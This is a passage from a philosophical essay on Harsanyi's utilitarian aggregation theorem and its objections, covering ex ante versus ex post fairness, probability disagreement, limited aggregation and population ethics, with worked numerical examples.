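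The proof assumes that we can combine any fruit for Ann with any fruit for Bob. A shorter proof by Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, does not need this assumption. It represents each person's utilities, and also W, as a list with one number for each possible world. If W's list were not a weighted sum of the individual lists plus a constant, we could shift some probability between worlds in a way that left everyone's expected utility the same but changed the expected value of W. This would violate Pareto indifference. But Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, since a W that is *minus* the sum of utilities satisfies it. We need the stronger condition in premise 3 to rule out a W that rises when people's utilities fall.

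### Where the weights come from

The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights are, but anonymity does if we can compare levels of well-being between people. Anonymity implies that a world with Ann at level 3 and Bob at 7 is as good as one with Ann at 7 and Bob at 3. Raising Ann from 3 to 7 must therefore add as much to the sum as raising Bob from 3 to 7. The same holds for any other pair of levels, so one function g turns well-being into utility for everybody, and W is g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ). Separability gave us the same formula, but g now also describes how good gambles are for a single person.

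If we know only people's preferences, we need some other source of weights. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from Harsanyi's theorem and add axioms that lead to relative utilitarianism, which scales each person's utility from 0 to 1. They weaken Arrow's requirements in two ways, one of which leads to setting this scale by the options now available, and the other to setting it by every possible alternative.

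Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, instead takes the weights from people's concern for each other. If three people value a certain gain to Ann 4, 2 and 1 times as much as a certain gain to Bob, society values it at the geometric mean, 2 times as much. Mori raises the worry that the weights would then reflect people's prejudices, and that someone with many friends would count for more than someone with none.

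### Not knowing who you will be

Harsanyi had published a different argument in 1953. An impartial observer ranks worlds as if she had an equal chance of being each person in them, with that person's tastes and circumstances. Suppose she obeys expected utility theory and, when she imagines being a particular person for certain, ranks prospects as that person does. She then ranks worlds by average utility, and so by the sum if the population is fixed. For example, if (10, 0) and (4, 4) are measured on her own utility scale, she prefers the first, because an even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, while the second gives her 4 for certain. Rawls agreed that we should choose principles of justice without knowing our own place in society, but he thought that Harsanyi's observer was gambling with society's most basic institutions. His own choosers have less information and aren't allowed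 to use probabilities. He argued that they would secure equal liberties and fair opportunities, and then make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Harsanyi answered that giving the worst off absolute priority would have extreme consequences. However, Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, point out that economists often design taxes by this rule without reaching extreme policies, because the rich respond to incentives. Expected utility theory can also accommodate much of Rawls's caution, since an observer who dreads ending up at the bottom will assign that position a very low utility, which lowers the average. But it can't accommodate a refusal to trade *any* loss at the bottom, however small, for *any* gain elsewhere.

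### Tossing a coin

The economist Peter Diamond objected to premise 2 in 1967. Suppose the robot has one theatre ticket, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and Ann and Bob have equal claims to it. Giving it to Ann leads to (1, 0), giving it to Bob leads to (0, 1), and these outcomes are equally good. Many people think that tossing a coin would be better than either, since it would give both of them a chance. But independence implies that the toss is no better, because replacing one of its possible outcomes with an equally good one doesn't change how good the toss is. If we replace (0, 1) with (1, 0), the toss leads to (1, 0) either way, so the original toss is only as good as giving Ann the ticket.

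Someone who sides with Diamond can evaluate prospects ex ante: work out each person's expected utility, then apply a rule that favours equality. One such rule sums the square roots of expected utilities, which gives 1 if the robot gives Ann the ticket and about 1.41 if it tosses a coin. This rule satisfies ex ante Pareto but violates independence. Also, once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, her expected utility is 1 and Bob's is 0, so a robot following the rule would toss again, and would do the same after every toss.

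Defenders of independence reply that we haven't described the outcomes in enough detail. A world where Bob goes without because he lost a fair toss is different from one where he goes without because the robot just picked Ann, and it may well be better. If so, the toss is a gamble between two worlds that are both better than those where the robot just picks someone, and independence allows us to prefer it. This also explains why the robot has no reason to toss again after the first toss.

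I find this reply fairly convincing as a defence of independence, but it requires the unfairness to be bad for Bob. If Ann and Bob have the same utilities in both worlds, Pareto indifference makes the worlds equally good, and the reply fails. Perhaps it is bad for a person to be passed over without a chance, so that giving Ann the ticket outright leads to something like (1, −0.1).

Another problem is that the proof relies on gambles in which any outcome can have any probability, but no prospect can lead *for certain* to a world where Bob lost a fair toss. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend freely recombining outcomes by saying that ethical theory may consider cases that are merely logically possible, but such a prospect is logically impossible.

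### The same chances in a different pattern

Another objection is to premise 3. In the following two prospects, heads and tails are equally likely.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Opposite fates | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Ann and Bob each have an even chance of 1 or 0 in both prospects, so ex ante Pareto makes the prospects equally good. Ex post egalitarians disagree, because they judge each possible outcome first and average afterwards. They prefer shared fate, which never leads to inequality, to opposite fates, which always does. For example, if the value of a world is total utility minus half the gap between Ann's and Bob's utilities, shared fate is worth 1 on average and opposite fates only ½. The prospects in step 4 of the proof have the same pattern, so an ex post egalitarian rejects the proof at that step.

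People's intuitions about the pattern differ. If 1 means living and 0 means dying, some people will prefer opposite fates, because then someone is sure to survive. But they too reject ex ante Pareto.

The conflict is sharper if the robot can either give Ann and Bob (4, 4) or toss a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The toss gives each of them an expected utility of 5, so ex ante Pareto favours it. But if we rank (4, 4) above both (10, 0) and (0, 10), we know the toss will lead to a worse world however the coin lands. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue against ex ante Pareto in "Decide as you would with full information!" (2013), which Greaves cites among the objections to this premise. If we would choose (4, 4) on learning that the coin will land heads, and also on learning that it will land tails, it would be strange to choose the toss just because we don't know which.

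Someone who accepts ex ante Pareto can answer that refusing the toss is worse for both Ann and Bob, by the measure we use for their good. This is a serious objection, but the Pareto principle seems less compelling for prospects than for worlds. If everyone is better off in one world than in another, nobody can complain afterwards that we chose it. The loser of the toss can complain, because they have 0 and could have had 4. An ex post egalitarian can keep the Pareto principle for worlds, and with it the welfarism theorem, while rejecting it for prospects.

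Prioritarians who add up square roots rank shared fate and opposite fates equally, but they face a similar conflict even when only one person is involved. Suppose Ann can have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of 4 for certain, or an even chance of 9 or 0. The gamble is better for her, because its expected utility is 4.5. But if we take the square root of each outcome before averaging, the gamble is worth 1.5 and the certain 4 is worth 2, so the gamble is worse overall although it affects only Ann. Prioritarians can avoid this by saying that the gamble is worse for Ann as well. But then the square roots are her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and W is a plain sum of them.

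### When people disagree about probabilities

So far Ann and Bob have agreed about how likely each outcome is. The version of Harsanyi's theorem in Blackorby and colleagues explicitly assumes this agreement. But if the premises are about preferences, each person ranks prospects by their own beliefs, and the theorem fails when those beliefs differ.

Suppose a reform would give Ann and Bob utilities of (30, −70) if international events go one way and (−70, 30) if they go the other, while the status quo gives (0, 0). These utilities come from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025), and "utility" here means preference. Ann thinks the events that favour her have a probability of 80%, so her expected utility from the reform is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10. Bob thinks the same events have a probability of only 20%, so his expected utility is also 10. Both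 want the reform, so it is better by ex ante Pareto, but its total utility will be −40 whichever way events go, compared with 0 under the status quo.

Economists call this spurious unanimity, because Ann and Bob disagree about both what is desirable and what is likely, and the two disagreements cancel out. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all vote to decide it by a two-thirds majority, since each side believes it has more than two-thirds of the voters.

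The theorem fails because premise 2 gives W a single set of probabilities, while ex ante Pareto requires two. W must rank bets that affect only Ann as she does, so it has to give the events that favour her a probability of 80%. For bets that affect only Bob, it has to give the same events a probability of 20%. If we weaken premise 3 so that W may ignore someone, W can satisfy the premises only by giving either Ann or Bob a weight of zero. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, credits the first results of this kind to Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979 and to Philippe Mongin in the 1990s.

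Eric Danan and colleagues studied people who each have a range of plausible probabilities instead of exact ones, and who prefer one option to another only if it does better across the whole range. In that case W can include everyone's utility as long as all the ranges overlap. Nakamura then allowed for degrees of plausibility, and the problem came back. W can include everyone's utility only if they all consider the same probability distribution *most* plausible. If Ann finds 50% most plausible and Bob 51%, W has to leave out the utility of one of them, even if each finds the other's estimate almost as plausible as their own.

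Uncertainty about one's own tastes is less damaging. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, suppose that each person has several utility functions and withholds judgement when these conflict. If society may not call one prospect at least as good as another when every individual declines to, W must include a weighted sum for every combination of the individuals' functions. W is then a set of sums instead of a single sum, and may leave some prospects unranked.

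Most attempts to avoid the impossibility restrict the Pareto condition. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler applied it only where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities, and Kurata and Nakamura apply their version only where everyone has the same tastes about the outcomes at stake. Mori replaces the Pareto condition with individual sovereignty, which says that if two options differ only in what happens to Ann, society should rank them as Ann does. Individual sovereignty can't hold without restriction when beliefs differ, as Mori shows with an example involving three possible events and two plans.

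| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's probability | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Bob's probability | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| Who does well under plan F | both | only Ann | nobody |
| Who does well under plan G | nobody | only Bob | both |

By Ann's probabilities, Bob has a 50% chance of doing well under either plan, while her own chance is 75% under F and 25% under G. By Bob's probabilities, Ann has a 50% chance under either plan, while his own chance is 25% under F and 75% under G. Each thinks the choice affects only themselves, but Ann wants F and Bob wants G, so society can't defer to both.

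Mori therefore requires society to defer only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of all the outcomes involved. W then has to be a weighted sum of people's self-regarding utilities, which describe their preferences about their own outcomes. Society's probabilities have to be an affine combination of individual ones, meaning that the weights on people's beliefs add up to 1. Society can now reject the reform with a total loss of 40, since Ann and Bob support it only because they disagree about its likely effects. One weakness is that some weights on beliefs may be negative. If Ann's probability is 80% and Bob's is 20%, weights of 1.25 and −0.25 give society a probability of 95%, which is further from Bob's view than Ann's is.

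None of this is a problem for Harsanyi if the premises are about what is good for people. We can then evaluate Ann's and Bob's prospects with the same probabilities, the ones the evidence best supports. Greaves reports a similar view from Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who hold that people's tastes deserve more deference than their factual beliefs. On this view the reform is bad for at least one of Ann and Bob, whatever they both think. The drawback is that someone has to decide which probabilities are right, and may then overrule a choice that everyone concerned has agreed to.

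### A sum of what?

Even if we accept all three premises, Harsanyi's theorem gives a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but utilitarians want a sum of well-being. Sen made this objection in 1976, and the economist John Weymark later formalized it. Fleurbaey and colleagues give an example in which each person's well-being is the cube of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so W is a sum of cube roots of well-being. W then ranks well-being levels of (27, 1) and (8, 8) equally, because 3 + 1 = 2 + 2, although the totals are 28 and 16. The premises can't rule this out, because they only concern how prospects rank, and measuring well-being as the cube of utility doesn't change any of those rankings.

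Sen also objected to the weights. If we halve all of Bob's utilities, we have to double his weight to keep the same ranking of prospects. In a genuinely utilitarian theory, the weights would stay the same whatever people's utilities were.

Sen is right that the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism by itself, but it does tie our view of inequality to our view of risk. Anyone who accepts the premises and anonymity can't be neutral about risk within a life and averse to inequality between lives. If everyone has the same function g, then (10, 0) is better than (4, 4) exactly when g(10) + g(0) is greater than 2g(4). Dividing by two, we get the condition for an even chance of 10 or 0 to be better for one person than a certain 4. So anyone who accepts the premises and anonymity, and thinks this gamble is better for Ann than a certain 4, has to prefer (10, 0) to (4, 4).

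To get from here to utilitarianism, we need what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, which says that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as high. This makes g a straight line. Broome thinks the hypothesis is implausible at first sight, since it implies that staking all one's well-being on double or nothing is just as good as keeping it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for it. The theorem and anonymity together require the same attitude to risk for everyone, and if there has to be a single correct attitude, neutrality stands out because it is the only symmetrical one. This is a reason to consider neutrality special, but I doubt it would persuade anyone who thinks a moderately good life is worth more than an even chance of a wonderful life or a worthless one.

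Greaves has a different answer to Sen and Weymark. Their objection assumes that well-being already has a precise scale, which von Neumann–Morgenstern utility might not match. She compares well-being to the size of a box. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which one fits through a door, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume. Similarly, before decision theory, people could say that one life was better than another, but "twice as good" had no exact meaning. Harsanyi chose one way to make it exact, and on that scale the utilitarian sum is correct. Greaves considers the dispute a matter of words, because there was no earlier, more precise doctrine that Harsanyi failed to capture.

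How convincing this is depends on whether there are other good ways to measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several:

- The time trade-off method gives a state of health the value ½ if two years in it are as good as one healthy year. It assumes that well-being adds up over time.
- The person trade-off method gives it the value ½ if having two people in that state is as good as having one healthy person. It assumes that well-being adds up across people, so it can't be used to argue for the sum.
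- Another method counts the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, and implies that more sensitive people gain more from the same improvement.
- We can also compare exchanges directly. A state is halfway between neutral and good if moving from neutral to that state is as good as moving from that state to good.

These methods can disagree with each other and with a scale based on gambles. Someone may consider two years with a bad back as good as one healthy year, and still refuse to exchange the bad back for a 60% chance of health and a 40% chance of a neutral state. Life with the bad back then scores 0.5 by the time trade-off and more than 0.6 by the gamble. I think the last method in the list is the most serious rival to Harsanyi's, because it assumes nothing about adding well-being over time or across people. If we can reliably make the comparisons it requires, well-being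 has a scale that doesn't depend on risk, and Sen's question is a real one.

The older utilitarians may also have been more definite than Greaves suggests. Sidgwick built a person's good from the goods of successive moments, which suggests a scale based on time. If he meant well-being measured on that scale, the theorem leaves open whether to maximise his sum.

But Greaves is right that changing the scale doesn't change which prospects are better. Measuring Ann's and Bob's lives by gambles gives a plain sum, and measuring them by time may give a sum of square roots, but both can describe the same ranking. Choosing a scale can't settle how much risk it is good for a person to take with their own life. Given Harsanyi's premises and anonymity, the answer to that question also determines how much inequality to accept between people.

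## Objections to adding benefits across persons

Many critics of utilitarianism think arguments like Harsanyi's treat trade-offs between lives too much like trade-offs within a life. If Ann goes to the dentist, she puts up with some pain and has healthier teeth later. But if she suffers so that Bob can have healthier teeth, nobody gets both the pain and the benefit.

Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians extend the principle of choice for one person to a whole society, and that utilitarianism therefore "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick was more concerned with using one person to benefit others. He argued that the person used has only one life and "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice".

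Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply to Rawls that many arguments for utilitarianism do not treat society as one large person. Harsanyi's impartial observer, who imagines having an equal chance of living each person's life, comes fairly close to what Rawls describes. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem does not, because its premises don't require anyone to imagine being someone else. Critics therefore have to show that adding benefits across persons is itself mistaken, not just that one argument for it fails.

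### Totals, compensation and containers

One objection is that nobody receives the total. If five people each have a headache, nobody has a headache five times as bad. This is true, but W measures how good a world is, not how good it is for any one person. The objection would also count against almost every other rule, since nobody receives the geometric mean of everyone's utility either. The exceptions are rules that, like the minimum, pick out one person's utility.

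Nozick objects that a person who bears a burden for the sake of others isn't compensated for it. Chappell and Meissner answer that we can justify a burden on Ann without compensating her, unless we assume that other people's interests give her no reason to accept it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer point out that anyone who supports taxing high earners to help people in need already agrees. And if we refuse to impose a small burden on Ann to spare Bob a large one, Bob bears the large one without compensation, and he too has only one life. Nozick's objection is more convincing when we would have to harm or use Ann, but then it concerns what agents may do rather than which world is better.

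A third complaint is that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable containers. Singer himself describes the view as if sentient beings were "receptacles of something valuable", so that breaking one doesn't matter if its contents can be poured into another without spilling any. Sen and Williams make a similar complaint, comparing people to petrol tanks. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has enough antivenom for only one of two poison victims. Because she sees that total well-being will be the same either way, she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens.

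Connie is missing something, but Chappell argues that a utilitarian needn't be like her. A utilitarian can value Ann's happiness and Bob's as distinct goods that matter equally, rather than as parts of a single good, total happiness. On this view, Connie should feel torn, and if she saves Ann, she should regret Bob's death for Bob's sake. Similarly, an art lover might smother a fire with one painting to save five others and still regret losing that one. This is a good answer to the complaint about attitudes, but it doesn't change how the sum ranks any two worlds. Critics who think that ranking is wrong need to give examples.

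### One life or five

Suppose one person will die without all of a scarce drug, while five others will each die without a fifth of it. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that we have no duty to save the five just because there are more of them, since no one stands to lose more than their own life. He would toss a coin to give all six an even chance of survival.

We can defend saving the five without adding benefits across people. By anonymity, saving Ann alone is as good as saving Bob alone. By strong Pareto, saving Bob and the other four is better than saving Bob alone. So saving the five is better than saving Ann. Leximin gives the same answer, though comparing only the lowest utilities gives a tie because somebody dies either way. Frances Kamm, who is sceptical of unlimited aggregation, reasons similarly that equal and opposing claims balance each other, and that the unbalanced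 claims on the larger side are the reason to save it.

Taurek would reject this argument because he doubts that either outcome is simply better, as opposed to better for Ann or better for Bob. But he can't call them equally good, because he would then presumably say the same if there were six people on the other side, and that would make saving five as good as saving those five and one more. So he has to leave the outcomes unranked, and no W can represent his view, because two numbers are either equal or one is greater.

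### The transmitter room

In T. M. Scanlon's 1998 example, equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. We can free him now only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes, or he must wait an hour for the match to end. Scanlon thinks we should free him now, whether one million people are watching or a hundred million. A utilitarian may have to disagree. If waiting lowers Jones's well-being by 1,000 units and the interruption lowers each viewer's by 0.001, the sum favours waiting once there are more than a million viewers.

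Parfit suggested that we side with Jones because he is much worse off than the viewers, not because small benefits don't add up. We can separate these explanations with cases where the small benefits go to badly off people. Giving five more years of life to each of a million children with cancer seems clearly better than giving one adult fifty more years, though each child gains less.

Priority to the worse off doesn't fully protect Jones, however. If W is a sum of utilities transformed by a fixed curve, each viewer's loss lowers W by some amount, so enough viewers will outweigh him. Chappell and Meissner think we should distrust any remaining discomfort, because people respond in much the same way to a million, a billion and far larger numbers. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because if Scanlon is right that the size of the audience doesn't matter, we should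 respond to all these numbers in the same way.

Parfit also attacked the principle that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. A year contains about half a million minutes. Suppose a community of just over a million people faces this choice once for each member. Everyone gains one year if the community always chooses the year, but two years if it always chooses the minutes, so following the principle every time is worse for everyone. Chappell and Meissner extend the argument to a single choice, arguing that giving everyone a minute is worth the same however often we do it. Critics of aggregation can reject this step because each person has a serious claim when two years are at stake over a million choices, but has only a minute at stake in a single choice.

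### From a death to a headache

Alastair Norcross argued in 1997 that enough headaches can be worse than a death. According to one argument for this conclusion, one death is less bad than a large number of people becoming paraplegic, which is less bad than a much larger number each losing an arm, and so on in small steps through lost fingers and broken toes to mild headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, some number of headaches must be worse than the death.

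To avoid this conclusion, we have to reject either transitivity or one of the steps. But we can make the steps as small as we like. If one of them fails, there are two harms that differ very little, yet no number of people suffering the milder one is worse than one person suffering the other, which is hard to believe.

Norcross also argued from risk. Suppose five million people with headaches would each drive to buy medication, despite a one-in-a-million risk of death from the drive. The headaches seem worse for them than the risks. But the risks will kill about five people on average, which is worse than one death. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) objects that drivers tend to treat such a small risk as zero, while Norcross's other story, in which poisonous gas threatens a whole city, leads people to exaggerate the risk, so we should be careful with both intuitions. But if the medication is worth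 the risk for each driver, ex ante Pareto implies that the five million journeys are an improvement, even though several people will probably die. Someone who always puts one life ahead of any number of headaches must either reject ex ante Pareto here or deny that curing a headache is worth any risk of death.

### Adding only the stronger claims

Many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save the one person rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, tries to explain both judgements. Kamm and Scanlon had earlier defended similar views. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* notes that even critics of aggregation admit it may have a role when the weaker claims are not much weaker.

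Philosophers call such views limited aggregation. *On Limited Aggregation*, by Patrick Tomlin, sets out Voorhoeve's version. In this version, everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to our help, which is stronger the more we would benefit them and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it, and we should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims. One rationale is that people are allowed to care more about themselves than about strangers, but only up to a point. For example, I am perhaps allowed to save my legs rather than a stranger's life, but not my finger.

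The difficulty arises when there is a third option. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, supposes that we can save one person from death (A), 100 people from serious injury (B) or 1,000,000 people from headaches (C).

| Choice | Are the weaker claims relevant? | What we should choose |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Yes | B, because 100 injuries outweigh one death |
| B or C | Yes | C, because 1,000,000 headaches outweigh 100 injuries |
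| A or C | No | A, because the headaches don't count against a death |

These verdicts form a cycle, so no W can represent them.

Voorhoeve avoids the cycle by testing each claim against the strongest competing claim in the whole set of options. The dying person's claim then makes the headaches irrelevant, so we should choose B. But if saving the dying person becomes impossible, we should switch from B to C. Mann illustrates a consequence of this rule with a case in which B would save 1,000 people from serious injury, while C would save 999 of them and cure a million headaches. The rule favours B, because the headaches are irrelevant next to the dying person's claim, even though neither B nor C would save that person.

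Adding an option that nobody would choose can also distort the result. Suppose we must either save one person or cure a million headaches, and we add the option of letting everybody die. If we measure claims from the worst outcome each person could face, all million headache sufferers now have claims as strong as the dying person's, and we should cure the headaches. Mann considers two other ways of measuring claims and finds counterexamples to both.

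Mann prefers to compare options in pairs. If some option loses to no other, we should choose it. If three options form a cycle, we should choose the one with the strongest case against the option that beats it. In the original case, the case for A over B is that A would save one life, the case for B over C is that B would prevent 100 injuries, and there is no case for C over A. So we should choose B. This is a sensible way to choose from a cycle, but it leaves the pairwise verdicts unchanged, so it doesn't give us a W.

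The cycle also causes trouble under risk. In Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, a captain has medicine for the people of one of three islands. One person on island A will otherwise die, 1,000 people on B will each lose an arm, and 1,000,000 on C will each lose a finger. In thick fog, the captain knows only that the ship is equally likely to be in one of three places:

- near A, with B further away
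- near B, with C further away
- near C, with A further away

In each place the third island is out of reach, and limited aggregation favours the further of the other two, despite a stressful delay for the people there. But always heading for the further island gives everyone the same one-in-three chance of rescue as always heading for the nearer one, and it adds the delay. It therefore gives everyone worse prospects. A defender of limited aggregation can reject ex ante Pareto or apply the test of relevance to expected harms, which favours the nearer island. With the second reply, the captain makes a choice that would be wrong in each of the three places if the fog lifted.

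### Combining two choices

Joe Horton argued in 2018 that limited aggregation faces a dilemma when we combine groups. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2024) restates the dilemma with four groups: one death, five lost limbs, 100 cases of paraplegia and 1,000 lost fingers. By assumption, the lost limbs outweigh the death and the lost fingers outweigh the paraplegia, but lost fingers don't count against a death. In the combined case, we can prevent either both the death and the paraplegia or both the lost limbs and the lost fingers.

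If we save the limbs and fingers, we have to explain why adding stronger claims to a winning side can make it lose. Between the death and the fingers alone, we should prevent the death. But when we add 100 cases of paraplegia to the death and only five lost limbs to the fingers, we switch to saving the limbs and fingers. If we instead prevent the death and the paraplegia, two groups that lost separately win together.

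Hart accepts the latter result. He thinks we should match claims with those closest to them in strength, so the paraplegia cancels out the lost limbs. Nothing is then left to outweigh the death, and the fingers no longer count. He adds that values often interact. For example, a football team can win because its players play well together, even if each is weaker than their opposite number.

Horton had tried to show that this result is absurd. In Horton's example, one pair of buttons lets us prevent either the death or the lost limbs, and another pair lets us prevent either the paraplegia or the lost fingers. If we can't reach both pairs at once, we should apparently save the limbs and then the fingers. With slightly longer arms, we could prevent the death and the paraplegia instead. Hart replies that our reach doesn't matter. According to Hart, we should make two separate choices if the pairs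 are independent, and a single choice if pressing a button in one pair limits what we can do with the other.

This reply makes arm length irrelevant, but what we should do still depends on which options are available. If all four combinations are possible, we should save the limbs and fingers. If we can only choose between that and preventing the death and the paraplegia, we should prevent the death and the paraplegia, even though neither outcome has changed. The separate comparisons also form a cycle, since the limbs outweigh the death, the paraplegia outweighs the limbs, the fingers outweigh the paraplegia, and the death takes priority over the fingers.

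### Refusing to add and having no world utility

One can refuse to add benefits across persons and still have a world utility. Thomas Nagel described a radically egalitarian policy that gives absolute priority to the worst off, and setting W equal to the lowest individual utility does this. Taken literally, as Chappell and Meissner note, this policy favours giving a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth over preventing a nuclear war that would start after that person's death. Leximin has no numerical W if utility can take any real value, but it still ranks all worlds in a single order that depends only on individual utilities and not on which options are available.

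Limited aggregation also relies only on facts about well-being, since these determine how strong each claim is. But the verdicts it gives on pairs of worlds don't fit together into a single order. This isn't just a fault in Voorhoeve's version. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, proves that no transitive ranking satisfies weak Pareto together with two principles of roughly the following kind:

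- Raising a very badly-off person by 10 is worth a loss of 1 to any number of people who remain well off.
- Taking 1 from one person is worth it if at least 1,000 others gain 2 each.

Suppose there are three poor people and 33,000 rich ones. We use the first principle once for each poor person, so each poor person gains 10 and each rich person loses 3 in total. We then take 1 from a poor person 33 times, 11 times from each, and each time give 2 to each of a different thousand rich people. Each step is an improvement according to one of the principles, but everyone ends up 1 worse off than at the start.

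A W that protects Jones against any number of viewers therefore has to weaken the second principle. One way is to give the worst-off person a weight of 1 and divide the weight by 1.01 for each place further up. The weights then sum to at most 101, however many people there are, so a large enough loss to Jones outweighs a tiny loss to each viewer. But people high in the ranking get almost no weight. Sakamoto applies these weights to the square roots of well-being and finds that, under the resulting W, it is better for a million people to have 100 each than for one to have 90, 999 to have 100 and the other 999,000 to have 300.

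Sakamoto proposes instead to require only that large gains to a sufficient *share* of the population outweigh a small loss to one person. His W combines average well-being with a penalty for each person below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50, the average has a weight of 0.8, and each unit by which someone falls short of 50 subtracts 0.2 from W. Freeing Jones raises him from 10 to 20 and lowers each viewer from 80 to 79. The smaller penalty raises W by 2, and the fall in the average lowers W by less than 0.8 however large the audience is, so we should free him. But a loss of 1 to Jones is acceptable if half of the viewers gain 10 each.

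This is a world utility, and for a fixed population it is a sum with one term per person. Its main drawback is that the number of unaffected people matters. If Jones loses 1 and a million viewers gain 0.5 each, W rises by about 0.2. With four million unaffected people as well, the average rises by only 0.1 and W falls by about 0.12. So the right decision about Jones may depend on how many ancient Egyptians there were. Sakamoto's W also adds up small benefits without limit among people below the threshold, so enough headaches among the badly off will still outweigh a life. Unlike limited aggregation, which protects people because of how much they stand to lose compared with others, it protects them because of how badly off they are.

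A defender of limited aggregation could accept the cycle and deny that "better than" is transitive. Muñoz argues in *Sources of Transitivity* that transitivity can fail even if values never change with context, as long as they have several dimensions that don't simply add up. On this view, a world's value can stay fixed when the options change, but it can't be a single number.

The other possibility is to treat limited aggregation as a view about what we ought to do and keep the plain sum as a view about which world is better. Then a world with one death may be better than a world with a million headaches, even though we ought to save the life. This preserves W but gives up consequentialism, and a robot built to maximise W would still cure the headaches.

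## Worlds with different or infinite populations

The rules so far compare worlds that contain the same people. Suppose Ann and Bob are deciding whether to have a child. Without a child their utilities will be (4, 4), and with one the family's will be (4, 4, 3). A function of two utilities gives no value to a list of three, so we need a further rule. As Greaves points out in *Population axiology*, our rule for a fixed population doesn't determine what that further rule should be. The sum and the average rank all two-person worlds the same way, but the child raises the sum from 8 to 11 and lowers the average from 4 to 3.67.

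### Three ways to extend the sum

For a world with n people, the main proposals are:

- Total: W = u₁ + … + uₙ
- Average: W = (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n
- Critical level: W = (u₁ − α) + … + (uₙ − α), where α is a fixed level, usually above zero

Utility here measures how good a person's whole life is for them. A life with utility 0 is neutral, meaning it is as good for the person as a life with nothing good or bad in it, and any life with utility above 0 is worth living. On the critical-level view, an extra person makes the world better only if their utility is above the critical level α.

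| World | Total | Average | Critical level (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 800 |
| 20,000 people at 0.1 | 2,000 | 0.1 | −38,000 |
| 100 people at 10 and ten at 1 | 1,010 | 9.2 | 790 |

The total puts the 20,000 people first and the original 100 last. The other two rules put the original 100 first.

The position of zero now affects how total utility ranks worlds, which it never did with a fixed population. If we subtract 0.2 from everyone's utility, the 20,000 people have a total of −2,000 and the 100 have 980, so the ranking reverses. Blackorby and colleagues suggest fixing everyone's scale by two reference points, with a neutral life at 0 and an excellent life at 1. This makes utilities fully comparable between people, but only by assuming that one person's excellent life is as good as another's.

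They also prove a theorem in favour of critical levels. It assumes continuity, strong Pareto, anonymity, and separability across worlds of different sizes, which means that adding the same people to two worlds never changes which is better. It also assumes that there is at least one world v to which we could add a person at some level α without making it better or worse. Then adding a person at α to any other world u doesn't make it better or worse either. By separability, u and v together are as good as u and v with a person added at α, and removing v from both sides leaves u as good as u with that person. We can therefore compare two worlds of different sizes by adding people at α to the smaller one until the sizes match, and then using the rule for a fixed population. W is then a sum of terms g(uᵢ) − g(α), and the total view is the case where g is a straight line and α is 0.

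### Repugnant and sadistic conclusions

If n people each have utility A, then more than nA/ε people who each have utility ε, for any ε above zero, have a larger total. For example, 10,001 people at 0.1 have a larger total than 100 people at 10. Ranking worlds by total utility therefore leads to what Parfit (1984) called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion very happy people, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, follows Parfit in describing such lives as made up of assembly lines, potatoes and Muzak.

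The average view avoids this but has a worse problem. If we add ten people at 1 to the 100 people at 10, the average falls to 9.2. If we instead add one person at −10, whose life is terrible, it falls only to 9.8, so by this measure adding the terrible life is better than adding ten lives worth living. Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. The average view also implies that if 100 people have lives at −10, creating another 100 at −9 is an improvement, because it raises the average to −9.5.

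Average utilitarianism also doesn't reliably avoid the Repugnant Conclusion if other people exist. Tarsney and Thomas show that it behaves like an additive view when a large enough part of the population is unaffected by our choices. If those people have average utility b, the overall average ranks our options almost exactly as the critical-level formula does with α = b. Suppose a million people have utility 0. Adding 100 people at 10 raises the average to 0.0010, while adding 20,000 people at 0.1 raises it to 0.0020.

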